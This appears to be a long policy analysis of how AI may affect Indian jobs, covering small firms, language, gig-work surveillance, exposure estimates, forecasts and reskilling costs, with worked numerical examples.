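If adapting a frontier model to a firm's work costs 20 million rupees, a company with 5,000 employees pays 4,000 rupees per employee, while a workshop with 20 pays 1 million per employee. Small firms therefore buy tools that do one thing, such as a camera system that spots defective parts or software that prepares tax returns. The Takshashila Institution also lists the need to change work processes and assess risks among the reasons AI spreads slowly, and small firms seldom have anyone to do either.

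Ravindran and colleagues want India to subsidise narrow tools for MSMEs instead of waiting for frontier models to get cheaper. They mention shared centres near Chennai where small car-parts makers pool machine-vision equipment. If 50 workshops of 20 people shared the 20-million-rupee cost, it would fall to 20,000 rupees per worker. The proposal is sensible, but most of the evidence for the tools' benefits comes from vendors and pilots, and IIT Madras is a partner in a Tamil Nadu programme to build such tools.

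Most Indian MSMEs are too small to turn saved time into job cuts. One estimate in the paper, of 63 million enterprises and about 110 million workers, implies fewer than two workers each. The government's count of registered enterprises is larger, at 74.7 million enterprises and 328 million workers, although the paper describes it as smaller. That count still averages only four or five workers per enterprise.

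A small firm can lose jobs because of AI even if it doesn't use AI itself. Suppose a large competitor automates and cuts its prices by 10%. If wages are 40% of the small firm's costs and it has no profit to spare, it would have to cut its wage bill by a quarter to match the new price. A study of which tasks MSMEs have automated would not measure this effect.

AI can help one small business at another's expense. A shopkeeper who makes posters with it saves money, while the freelance designer who used to make them loses a customer. Ravindran and colleagues estimate that an AI-generated image costs from under one rupee to about 10 rupees, while a human designer charges 150–3,000 rupees for comparable work. They call this comparison weak, partly because it relies on American subscription prices. But even 50 attempts at 4 rupees each would cost only 200 rupees.

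### English and regional languages

The white paper relies on practitioners' reports for its claim that AI handles callers who switch languages poorly. Ravindran and colleagues add that nobody has published a rigorous benchmark for Indian speech that mixes languages. That claim is too strong, because *Multilingual and code-switching ASR challenges for low resource Indian languages* (Diwan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of speech recognition in mixed Hindi and English and mixed Bengali and English. The organisers' baseline system had a word error rate of 32%. However, the recordings were tutorials, not calls from angry customers, and the system is now five years old.

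A more recent test, IndQA, which OpenAI released in November 2025, has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-5 scored about 35%. OpenAI kept questions that its earlier models got wrong, so the low score partly reflects the design of the test. The score also doesn't measure how well today's models would handle a complaint about a telephone bill. The practitioners may be right about the gap, but its current size is unclear.

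The cost gap between using AI models in Indian languages and in English has already narrowed. Customers pay by the token, and models used to split Indian scripts into many more tokens than English. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives an example of a text that had taken 116 tokens in Tamil and 27 in English, but took 35 and 24 with OpenAI's new model. One change to the software cut the cost of the Tamil text from more than four times that of the English to about 1.5 times.

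Weak AI performance protects jobs because it raises the wage above which automation saves money. If the AI resolves only 40% of mixed-language calls, the employer saves money only when a minute of human work costs more than 16 rupees, compared with 11 rupees if it resolves 60%. Call centres that serve Indian customers in regional languages often pay less than those that serve foreign customers, so both low pay and weak AI performance protect their agents' jobs.

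If AI can't follow a Tamil-speaking caller, it can't suggest a good reply to the agent either. The agent then misses out on the 15% rise in productivity that support workers elsewhere got from AI assistance, and on any higher pay that might come from it. Callers also lose out if a company uses such AI to answer their calls anyway.

Agents who work in English are less protected than those who work in regional languages. In *The Returns to English-Language Skills in India* (2013), Mehtabul Azam, Aimee Chin and Nishith Prakash estimated that men who spoke fluent English earned 34% more per hour than men who spoke none. AI that converses well in English could reduce that advantage in call-centre work, including for people whose families paid for an English-language education. Regional-language agents may not stay protected for long either, since a supplier can give every client a better Tamil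 model on the same day.

### Cities and villages

Makhana Mornings' *India's AI skills challenge looks different across cities and villages* (2026) reports on an October study by the Indian business school Great Lakes. It calls an occupation "exposed" if its tasks overlap more than average with what AI can do.

| Share of employment covered by the study | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 48.3% | 15.0% |
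| Exposed, with potential for AI to assist the worker | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Exposed, without that potential (by subtraction) | 32.5% | 10.7% |

City workers face about three times as much potential harm from AI as rural workers, and nearly four times as much potential benefit. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates rely on descriptions of American tasks to assess Indian occupations and exclude street sellers, for whom data were lacking. The direction of the gap is unsurprising because so many rural workers farm.

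Villagers may lose more as users of services than as workers. Ravindran and colleagues worry that a "frontier tax", the extra price of the most capable models, could keep AI-assisted diagnosis and legal advice in the big cities. This is more convincing for law than for medicine because, by their own account, poor infrastructure, lack of training and the cost of deployment hold hospitals back more than the quality of the models. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. This software is a narrow tool rather than a frontier model, but a clinic still needs an X-ray machine to use it.

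About 82% of rural households had a smartphone in 2025, compared with 91% of urban ones. Only about 4% of rural households and 22% of urban ones had a computer in 2022–23. Someone in a village can therefore probably ask a chatbot about a crop disease, but would struggle to do AI-assisted office work from home.

### Informal workers

The white paper's seven sub-types come almost entirely from formal employment. Ravindran and colleagues expect AI to affect informal workers mainly through prices, customers' spending, credit and the apps that assign gig work. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* similarly finds limited displacement risk in sectors that employ many people at low productivity, but informal workers such as street cooks can lose income even if machines never replace them.

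If a call-centre agent who spends 6,000 rupees a month on meals, auto-rickshaws and a part-time cleaner is laid off and stops spending it, the people who provide these services lose that income. The agent may also start delivering food, which leaves fewer orders for each existing rider. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) cites an earlier survey of food-delivery workers in which 9% gave the loss of a job as a reason for joining delivery apps and about 32% had been unemployed beforehand.

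AI could also help some informal workers and harm others. A lender that uses AI to read digital payment records may offer a loan to a shopkeeper who has no collateral, but reject a vegetable seller whose customers pay in cash. The white paper doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. Measuring them would require tracking incomes across whole neighbourhoods, because a survey of call centre employees would miss informal workers such as cleaners.

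Online freelancers are more directly at risk. UNDP's *Lessons from online gig work in India and Indonesia* (2025) points out that generative AI can do many jobs that people find through freelance websites, but it can't deliver food or clean a house. AI also matches freelancers with clients and monitors their work.

### Whether the new roles are good jobs

Besides robot operators and escalation specialists, the white paper lists AI trainers, conversation designers and engineers who fit AI into a client's operations. Ravindran and colleagues could not find a reliable public count of sewer cleaners who have retrained as robot operators.

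It is still unclear whether the new roles are stable jobs or piecework, and the difference matters a good deal for pay. Suppose an agent earns 30 rupees per case and handles 40 cases a day, earning 1,200 rupees. AI then takes over the easy cases, and the remaining ones take twice as long as the old average. The agent now handles 20 cases a day and earns 600 rupees for the same hours of harder work. A salaried agent would still earn 1,200 rupees, and the employer would bear the cost of the slower cases.

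India's official employment survey records whether people are salaried, casual or self-employed, but its occupational categories are too broad and too old to identify AI escalation specialists, who would probably be counted with other customer-service workers. An extra question about whether someone supervises software would help identify them.

Workers whose signature the law requires are in a stronger position. AI can draft a company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant may certify them. An accountant who uses AI can therefore spend less on junior bookkeepers and still charge for certification. Ravindran and colleagues expect qualifications that carry such legal authority to become more valuable, even as AI reduces the need for trained people to do routine bookkeeping.

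### Pay and surveillance in gig work

Deshmukh links to an article in The Hindu whose headline about the white paper mentions surveillance and work stress. The researchers list both only as questions for future research, though the headline could suggest that they found them. CeRAI's gig-work study is better evidence on job quality.

For that study, Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and in Bengaluru, mostly in person. They also interviewed 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates by video. The workers drove passengers, delivered food and groceries, or did home services such as electrical repairs. One of the researchers had worked for a gig platform. The interviews can show what happens to workers, but 16 are too few to show how often it happens. Several of the most serious claims came from the other interviewees rather than from workers.

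Some workers were clearly better off. An electrician who had tried handing out visiting cards without success now supported his family and had paid off debts with work from a platform. However, some interviewees said that apps sent orders more slowly just as a worker approached a bonus. A researcher with the platform's data could test this by comparing orders per hour just below the bonus threshold with orders per hour further below it, in the same area and at the same time of day.

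During the fieldwork, grocery-delivery workers in Delhi went on strike because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. They switched off their IDs and stopped taking orders. Colleagues whose pay had not changed joined them, and the company raised its rates.

A main finding of Kumar and Narayanan's study is that AI manages the workers while the workers believe a human is making the decisions. The strike complicates this finding, because somebody at the company evidently had the power to change the rates. An algorithm may assign each order, but people choose the rules it follows. The workers therefore seem at least partly right, and blaming only the algorithm would leave them with nobody to negotiate with.

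Platforms monitor workers closely, and the checks sometimes fail. Apps require selfies to confirm that the registered worker is doing the job and wearing the uniform. One worker was penalized for not wearing the company T-shirt although he had it on in the photograph, while another said that his friend sometimes used his ID without being detected. Interviewees also described platforms that track workers' location after they turn the app off and monitor which rival apps they use. One platform, however, used its data to log drivers off after a set number of hours so that they wouldn't drive while tired.

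Other Indian research suggests that these problems affect more than a few workers. IT for Change's *There's no ghost in the machine* cites a 2024 assessment by FairWork India, which found that many platforms sort workers into tiers by performance and give higher tiers priority for time slots. A rider who falls ill for a week may then get worse slots, which makes it harder to return to a higher tier. Madhulika, Sanjay and Vaidya (2025), in *Digital Bosses*, report extensive use of algorithmic management in warehouses as well as in ride-hailing and delivery.

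Surveillance can also make automation easier. *The hidden cost of India's AI boom* (Datta, 2026) describes technicians at a textile factory in Nagpur with recording devices strapped to them, and women in Tamil Nadu who wear smart glasses as they pack goods. Chinese and American companies use such recordings to train robots, which makes it more likely that the head-mounted cameras in Karur serve the same purpose.

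### Pace, stress and blame in offices

Office workers could face some of the same pressures. A call-centre supervisor can listen to only a few of each agent's calls, but software can score all of them. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains Come at a Cost* (2025) cites Cornell University research in which AI monitoring increased stress and resistance and worsened performance in several studies. The studies did not cover Indian workers, who may react differently, especially if they have fewer other jobs to choose from.

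AI can also make work harder without closer monitoring. Suppose 60% of a call centre's calls are easy and take 5 minutes, while the rest are hard and take 12. An agent who talks for six hours a day handles about 46 calls, of which 18 are hard. Once AI handles the easy calls, the agent can take only 30 a day, all of them hard. If the manager keeps the old target of 46, the agent will miss it every day. Even with a fair target, the agent no longer has easy calls as a rest between hard ones.

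The gig-work study found targets that stayed the same when the work got harder. Drivers told Kumar and Narayanan that the app made no allowance for traffic, and one platform recorded a trip as late after five minutes. Warehouse targets were not adjusted for floods or heat.

The IIT Madras white paper also found that workers took the blame for events they didn't control. One driver said his platform deactivated drivers when a customer complained about an accident, even if somebody else had caused it. Other interviewees described deactivations without explanation or a clear way to appeal. Workers could complain by chat, but they found that the chatbots dealt poorly with penalties, and they wanted to speak to a person who would be required to answer within a fixed time.

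In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. Workers who check AI's output face this risk. A clerk who has to approve 300 invoices in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and will miss some errors however careful he is. A chartered accountant who certifies accounts also risks blame, but can charge for that risk and refuse to sign. Ravindran and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for errors in most of the jobs they describe, apart from auditing and driving. They suggest reporting AI incidents systematically, which would help the clerk only if the reports recorded how much time he had for each invoice as well as who approved it.

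## How many Indian jobs are exposed to AI

CeRAI's white paper sorts the effects of AI into types but leaves counting the jobs of each type to later research. Other organisations have published national figures, and those from 2026 alone range from about 4% of Indian jobs to roughly 40% (197 million jobs). Much of the gap exists because the organisations count different things, not because they disagree about what AI can do.

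News reports also tend to mix up exposure, forecasts and observed effects. An exposure estimate covers only what AI could do in today's jobs. A forecast gives the number of jobs in some future year, so it depends on growth and prices as well as AI. An observed effect is a past change that researchers can trace to AI. In October the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that AI had affected 4% of Indian jobs, but the World Bank Group official who gave the figure was talking about jobs at risk.

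### How researchers build an exposure score

Researchers usually start with a list of tasks for each occupation. They rate how much AI could help with each task, average the ratings, and multiply the average by the number of people in the occupation.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built one of the best-known sets of scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). A task gets 1 point if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It gets half a point if the model would need extra software built around it to do that, and zero otherwise. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. A hypothetical accounts clerk might score as follows.

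| Task | Rating |
|---|---|
| Enter invoices | 1 |
| Match payments to invoices | 1 |
| Write to customers who pay late | 1 |
| Prepare the monthly accounts | 0.5 |
| Collect cash from shops | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 |

This score doesn't mean AI can do 70% of the clerk's job. If the five tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for the first four, the clerk saves 40% of the working day and still has five tasks to do.

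The last step, from scores for occupations to a figure for a country, leaves the most room for choice. For example, a country might have 10 accounts clerks who score 0.7, 30 shop assistants who score 0.3 and 60 farm workers who score 0.05.

| What the researcher reports | All 100 workers | The 40 outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 19% | 40% |
| Workers who score at least 0.5 | 10% | 25% |
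| Workers who score at least 0.25 | 40% | 100% |

A researcher could honestly report anything from 10% to 100% without changing a single rating.

Another widely used index, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021), rates abilities, such as understanding speech, instead of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues, of Ashoka University, applied both indices to Indian workers and found that women were on average 35% more exposed than men on Felten's index and 15% more exposed on Eloundou's. Women probably are more exposed, since the result holds on both indices, but the 35% figure means little because Felten's scale has no natural zero. A percentage difference on it is like calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

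The same researchers found the highest exposure in richer states such as Maharashtra, Karnataka and Kerala, and the lowest in poorer ones such as Bihar and Jharkhand. If exposure leads to job losses, a programme that spends the same amount per person in every state would send much of its money to states that lose fewer jobs.

### American tasks and Indian jobs

Both indices rely on O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor funds. It describes about 900 occupations, with 10 to 30 tasks for each, based on surveys of American workers and expert reviews. India has no equivalent, so most researchers who want an Indian figure apply American scores to Indian workers.

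But Indians with the same job title may do different work. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind generative AI mainly affects, even in occupations that count as highly exposed. If the accounts clerk spends half the week collecting cash and divides the rest equally among the other four tasks, the score falls from 0.7 to 0.44.

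American task lists therefore probably overstate exposure in India as a whole, but they may understate it in business process outsourcing (BPO). Foreign clients tend to send India work they can specify in writing and check remotely. A clerk in Chennai may spend all day entering invoices, a job that would score 1.

The lists also fit some occupations better than others. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026), in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a review for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, think it safer to assume that work is similar across countries for software engineers than for farmers. Farming depends heavily on the local climate and equipment.

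Matching the occupations adds further errors. Ahmed and colleagues had to convert American job codes into international ones, then into an older Indian classification, and then into the current one. The employment survey uses broad categories, so they ended up with 70 groups and gave each the simple average of the American scores that matched it. A group with one occupation that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.1 therefore gets 0.5. If 95% of the Indians in the group work in the second occupation, the score should be 0.14.

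The International Labour Organization (ILO) has tried task lists other than O*NET. The international classification of occupations matches most countries' official statistics, but it has only 4 to 14 tasks per occupation and groups orthopaedic surgeons with all other specialist doctors. A Polish list has almost 30,000 tasks. The ILO's researchers argue that Poland's economy has features of both richer and poorer countries, which may make its jobs a better guide than American ones. *GenAI and the Future of Work in India* (Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta, 2026) combines ILO scores with India's 2023–24 employment survey to sort occupations into manual work, work AI can augment and work it can automate. This avoids some of the problems with O*NET, but it still doesn't draw on a survey of the tasks Indian workers do.

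Ratings also go out of date. Hurulle and Ekanayake discuss a 2025 study by Dominski and Lee, which used AI models to estimate how much of each task AI could perform. The estimate for customer-service representatives rose from about 50% for the models of late 2022 to about 80% for those released two years later. The results also depended on which model did the rating. Claude's ratings put interior designers among the 40 occupations whose exposure had risen most, while ChatGPT's did not.

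The older scores still seem to rank occupations fairly well. Ahmed and colleagues compared them with Anthropic's data on the tasks people used Claude for during one week in February 2026. The correlation across occupations was 0.76 for Felten's index and 0.84 for Eloundou's. However, Anthropic matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks, so the comparison can't show whether those tasks describe Indian jobs.

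### What each estimate counts

Goldman Sachs published the most detailed of the recent estimates. It left out farming and varied its assumptions about how complex a task AI can handle (IANS, *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool*, 2026). The estimate that 4% of Indian jobs are at risk comes from Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, in an interview at the Indian launch of the Bank's annual development report (Times of Oman, *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, 2026). The 197 million figure comes from the Great Lakes study of cities and villages (Pudhari News, *AI Impact on Jobs*, 2026, in Marathi).

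| Who made the estimate | Date | Population | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund, as NITI Aayog cites it | Cited October 2025 | Jobs in India | Jobs with "high exposure" | 25% |
| Goldman Sachs | July 2026 | Non-farm workers | Tasks that generative AI could perform | 9–17% |
| Goldman Sachs | July 2026 | Non-farm workers | Jobs with a meaningful risk of substitution | 8–12% |
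| Goldman Sachs | July 2026 | Non-farm workers | Jobs that AI is likely to complement | 42–48% |
| Ashoka University | July 2026 | Non-farm employees and casual workers | Occupations ranked by exposure, compared with job growth | No national percentage |
| World Bank | August 2026 | Jobs in all low- and middle-income countries | Jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% |
| Neelkanth Mishra, World Bank Group | October 2026 | Jobs in India | Jobs "at risk of disruption" | Slightly over 4% |
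| Great Lakes | October 2026 | Jobs in India | Jobs that include routine tasks | 197 million |
| ICRIER's sector analysis | Undated | The economy in four groups | Likely effects on each group | No national percentage |

The Goldman Sachs and World Bank estimates differ less than their percentages do. Ahmed and colleagues' figures imply that India has about 490 million workers aged 15 to 59, including 300 million outside farming. Goldman's 8–12% of non-farm jobs is then 24–36 million jobs, or 5–7% of the total. Mishra's 4% of all jobs is about 20 million, which is still about twice the number of people who work in technology and customer service in India.

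Rich countries have a much higher share of jobs at risk, 14.2% according to a World Bank figure reported in Business Today's *India’s white collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026). The difference is probably because more people in poorer countries do physical work, which Goldman Sachs also considers less exposed. Having more farmers in the country doesn't lower the risk to an individual Indian accounts clerk.

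Goldman's figures could be reported as showing that at most 12% of non-farm jobs are at risk from AI, or that AI will affect 50–60% of them. The higher figure adds the jobs that AI will complement, which are not necessarily safe.

Goldman also expects AI to add 0.4 percentage points a year to India's productivity growth over the next decade, or 0.8 points if the technology advances faster. These forecasts roughly indicate how much of the exposed work the bank expects employers to give to AI. If AI did 9% of tasks without human labour, output per worker would rise by about 10%, but a gain of 0.4 points a year adds up to only 4% in ten years. The ratio is almost the same in the faster scenario, at 8% out of a possible 20%. The comparison is loose because the productivity forecast seems to include farming, but it suggests that people would still do more than half of the exposed work for at least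 a decade.

The figure of 197 million refers to routine jobs, which overlap only partly with jobs that AI can do. A factory packer's work is routine, for example, but a language model can't pack boxes. If three in ten workers live in cities, the study's urban and rural shares imply that 25% of all jobs, or about 120 million, are exposed to AI. Pudhari nevertheless reported in its headline that all 197 million jobs were in danger.

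Even the 25% figure is hard to interpret, because an occupation counts as exposed if its overlap with AI is above average, and some occupations would be above average even if AI could do almost nothing.

ICRIER's *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* divides the economy into four groups instead of giving a single percentage. It predicts little displacement for now in low-productivity sectors. In manufacturing, it predicts selective automation and chances to sell more services with the goods. AI may help workers in knowledge-intensive services, but many will need advanced training. The paper also predicts large productivity gains in the public and social sectors. This breakdown could be more useful to a ministry than a national percentage because the groups need different policies, but predictions this general are hard to prove wrong.

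Some older estimates were far higher. An article from CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, says Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that automation would take over 69% of India's formal jobs by about 2030. But their 2013 study covered 702 American occupations and had no figure for India. In 2016, Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, said automation threatened 69% of all Indian jobs.

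Kim's 69% and Mishra's 4% differ because they measure different things, not because Indian jobs became safer. Kim's figure covers every kind of computer and machine, including factory robots, and ignores whether employers would find them worth buying, while Mishra's covers only AI. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap still repeats a version of the older claim, saying that over 60% of formal jobs are "susceptible to automation by 2030".

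### NITI Aayog's scenarios for technology jobs

The main Indian forecast comes from the same roadmap. NITI Aayog counts 7.5–8 million technology workers in 2023, including those in other industries, and expects 6 million by 2031 in a bad case and 10 million in a good one. It assigns no probabilities to these scenarios, so they don't imply that the number will end up near 8 million.

The roadmap makes two main assumptions about IT services. It expects the industry to grow by 3–9% a year and the price that clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5–8% a year. If *g* is the growth in revenue and *p* the growth in the price per worker, then

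jobs in 2031 = jobs in 2023 × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *p*))⁸.

Starting from 7.75 million jobs, the ends of the two ranges give these results.

| Revenue growth per year | Growth in price per worker per year | Jobs in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 5.3 million |
| 3% | 5% | 6.6 million |
| 9% | 8% | 8.3 million |
| 9% | 5% | 10.5 million |

NITI Aayog's scenarios fall just inside this range. They needn't match it exactly, because the roadmap extends its IT services results to technology workers in other industries. Changing either assumption by one percentage point a year changes the 2031 total by about 600,000 jobs, and nobody can forecast an industry's revenue that precisely for eight years.

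AI is one of several influences on the industry's employment. The roadmap lists political instability and competition from AI-based firms in clients' own countries among the risks, and the growth of foreign companies' Indian offices among the opportunities. If the industry employs 6 million people in 2031, the scenario alone won't show how many jobs AI removed.

NITI Aayog developed these scenarios with the consultancy BCG and with NASSCOM, the technology industry's association, and executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and Teleperformance sat on the expert council. The roadmap calls the bad case business as usual and makes the good case depend on a national programme it recommends. This gives NITI Aayog and its partners a reason to make the two cases look far apart. One foreword promises "up to 4 million new opportunities", although growth from 8 to 10 million would add only 2 million.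 The 4 million is probably the difference between the two scenarios.

So far, the job numbers are closer to the good case. India's six largest listed IT companies have cut about 64,000 jobs, but the wider technology sector, including foreign companies' offices, added nearly 700,000 in three years, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by IANS. At that rate, the sector would grow from 7.75 million jobs in 2023 to about 9.6 million in 2031. However, the two organisations may define the sector differently, and AI agents were much weaker for most of those three years than they are now.

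### What researchers have observed

In *AI, firms and wages*, the most careful Indian study of cause and effect, Copestake, Pople and Stapleton (2021) examined job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, before ChatGPT. The advertisements came from India's largest jobs website, which had about 60% of the online market, and included 15.5 million for service-sector jobs. The researchers took a request for machine-learning skills as a sign that a company was adopting AI. The share of advertisements with such a request rose from 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019.

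The researchers used each company's advertisements from the start of the decade to work out how closely its occupations matched the tasks described in AI patents, then considered only the growth in AI hiring that this earlier exposure predicted. Simply comparing companies would mislead, because a fast-growing bank may advertise for AI specialists and clerks at the same time. They compared 2010–12 with 2017–19 for companies that had advertised in both periods, and left out IT and education because those industries produce AI as well as use it.

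Companies that adopted AI later advertised fewer jobs. An extra 1% of growth in a company's AI vacancies in a city reduced growth in its other vacancies by 3.61 percentage points, and growth in the median pay offered for those other jobs by 2.6 points. The effect on pay offers was negative at almost every level except the lowest.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Taken literally, 10% more growth in AI vacancies would cut the growth in other vacancies by 36 points. Something else that affected the same occupations, such as ordinary office software, could also explain the results. The researchers controlled for region, industry and company size, but that doesn't rule this out. Similar research found a decline in the United States but not in Britain.

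The study left out new companies and the industries that build AI, so it doesn't show whether India as a whole lost jobs. Its method would also work less well today. In 2017, a company often had to hire a machine-learning specialist to use AI, but now it can rent a chatbot from LimeChat instead.

More recent evidence is less worrying but much weaker. Ahmed and colleagues followed employees and casual workers outside farming from 2018–19 to 2025. As a share of the working-age population, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 0.6 percentage points. The least exposed fifth grew by 1.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the index, and occupations in between hardly grew. India gained about 2.4 million software, database and network professionals. It also gained 740,000 keyboard operators, including typists and data-entry clerks, although Goldman Sachs considers clerical work the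 most likely to be replaced.

This shows that high exposure hasn't yet led to general job losses in those occupations, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because about half of the period came before ChatGPT. An occupation that grew from 100 to 130 workers by 2022 and then shrank to 115 would still show 15% growth over the whole period. To find an effect of generative AI, the researchers would need to compare growth before and after 2022 in exposed and less exposed occupations.

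Pay hasn't closely followed exposure to AI. Median real pay rose by 22.6% for professionals but fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals, though both groups include highly exposed occupations. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that workers in the group whose pay fell may not have the skills employers want.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is not yet replacing large numbers of jobs in most developing countries, but is putting growing pressure on countries that depend on call centres and back offices. This fits the Indian evidence from the ICRIER survey by Mishra and colleagues, in which total IT employment is still growing but many firms report fewer entry-level jobs.

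### Data that would improve the estimates

Ahmed and colleagues want India to survey workers about their tasks, how important each task is, and how they use AI. The survey could also record hours, so that a clerk who spends half the week collecting cash no longer gets the same score as one who never leaves the office. Covering every occupation would be expensive. Hurulle and Ekanayake suggest starting with a few industries and checking how much local tasks differ from those in O*NET. BPO and bookkeeping would be good places to start, because American task lists may be badly wrong for these jobs and AI can already do much of the work.

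An index built from Indian data won't necessarily be better. Copestake and colleagues found that the patent-based index predicted which companies would look for AI skills, but a measure other researchers had applied to India did not. Any new Indian index should pass a similar test before a ministry relies on it.

A task survey also doesn't measure which employers use AI. The World Bank has begun collecting this information in a 2026 survey of AI adoption in seven countries, which included 1,355 Indian firms. It asked firms what they use AI for, such as translation, writing or dealing with customers. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and most Indian enterprises are smaller. To learn what happened to jobs after a firm adopted AI, researchers would have to survey the same firms every year about staff, contractors and vacancies they decided not to fill.

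Exposure scores and firm surveys don't track what happens to people after they leave a job. Interviewers for India's employment survey visit each household only a few times over several months, so the survey can't follow a call-centre agent who becomes a delivery rider two years later. The records of the Employees' Provident Fund, a compulsory retirement scheme for many formal workers, could help. Members keep the same account number when they change employers, so researchers with access to anonymised records could see which workers left a firm after it adopted AI and whether they found another formal job.

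Those records would need an occupation code, which employers could add when they enrol a worker. The records would still miss anyone who moved into informal work, where a fall in income is most likely. A yearly sample survey of people who had dropped out of the records could show what they do now and how much they earn.

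## Reskilling and moving workers to new jobs

Nobody knows how many Indians need training for another job, because there are no records of where displaced workers go. The word "reskilling" is also confusing because people use it for four different things.

| Kind of help | What the worker gets | A fair test of whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| AI awareness | A general idea of what AI can and can't do | Whether the person uses AI more sensibly |
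| Learning AI tools for the present job | Practice with software the employer uses | Whether the person's work gets faster or better |
| Training for a different job | New skills and usually a certificate | Whether the person gets that kind of job |
| A worker-transition pathway | Training, income meanwhile, a placement and later help | Earnings some years later, compared with similar people who had no help |

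The 500 videos that IIT Madras is making are a form of awareness-raising. So is the national AI literacy initiative that, according to CeRAI, the institute co-leads with Google and the Central Square Foundation, an education non-profit. CeRAI also wants to help develop courses that teach government officials to use and oversee AI in the jobs they already have.

In his announcement, according to Jagran, Kamakoti promised only to propose training for a different job, not to provide it. The published paper, as quoted by IANS, recommends more ambitious pathways. These are by far the most expensive of the four kinds of help, and the only kind designed for unemployed people who still have rent to pay.

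### A pathway for one call-centre worker

Suppose Meena is 32 and earns 20,000 rupees a month answering calls for a telecom company in Coimbatore. Her wages and job options are invented, but the cost of her course comes from official figures, and her income support is based on Indian schemes and law.

A call-centre agent's pathway to a new job should start before she loses her current one. Her employer knows months in advance that a bot will take over the simple calls, and roughly how many agents it will still need. A national score of exposure to AI is a poor substitute for that knowledge. But the employer may prefer to keep quiet, because agents who hear about the bot may leave before it is ready.

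Next, Meena needs help choosing a growing occupation that she can realistically enter. She could compete for one of the few posts as an AI escalation specialist, take a shop job that requires no training and pays 14,000 rupees a month, or train for four months as a hospital dialysis assistant and earn 18,000. A long list of courses won't help her much. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) point out in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* that people with training vouchers in the United States have to choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on results.

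Meena decides on the hospital. The best guide to the cost of her course is the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), India's national skills scheme. From 2015 to 2022, the skills ministry released 101.94 billion rupees for it and certified 11 million people, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2025), the government's auditor. That is about 9,300 rupees each. But only 5.6 million earned their certificates through short courses or special training projects. The others had their existing skills tested and certified, which is much cheaper. If the testing had cost nothing, each certified trainee would have cost about 18,200 rupees.

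By studying full-time for four months, Meena gives up 56,000 rupees that she could have earned in the shop, about three times the cost of the course. A state insurance scheme for employees who earn up to 21,000 rupees a month has paid people who lose their jobs half their old wages for up to 90 days, which would give her 30,000 rupees. Under the Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, an employer that retrenches a worker must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker. Meena would get about 10,000 rupees from the fund, leaving her 16,000 short of her lost earnings. If her fixed-term contract had run out instead, her employer would not have owed the reskilling payment.

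Placement should also start early. Before the course begins, a hospital can agree to interview everyone who passes and tell the training provider which machines to teach. Someone should contact Meena within a few weeks after she starts work, when a problem with night shifts or childcare could still make her quit, and again after a year or two to record what she earns.

The course and the lost income cost 74,200 rupees in total. The hospital pays 4,000 rupees a month more than the shop, so recovering that cost takes about 19 months. At PMKVY's reported placement rate, only 41% of trainees would get the better job, which lowers the average gain to 1,640 rupees a month and lengthens the payback period to 45 months. Even if Meena gets the hospital job, she earns less than she did at the call centre.

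Reskilling a tenth of India's 1.65 million business process workers would cost about 12 billion rupees. India could afford this, since it is a fifth of the four-year budget for the fourth phase of PMKVY, the government's skills training scheme. But most of the money would have to go on supporting people while they train, which skills schemes don't normally pay for.

### Training with employers

The best evidence for training comes from American programmes that train people for a particular industry and work closely with its employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. Each used a lottery to choose among suitable applicants. Those who got a place earned 14–38% more than the others in the year after training.

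Researchers have followed the participants in three of the evaluations for longer. The Year Up figures come from Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, which describes Year Up despite its title.

| Programme | Participants | Length | Latest gain in yearly earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults | 2–32 weeks of job training | 12% after six to seven years | $4,459–7,527, net of services the comparison group used |
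| Project Quest | Low-income adults, mostly Hispanic women | One to three years | 15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus college costs |
| Year Up | Ages 18–24, not in full-time work or study | Six months of classes and a six-month internship | 30% in year seven | About $28,290 |

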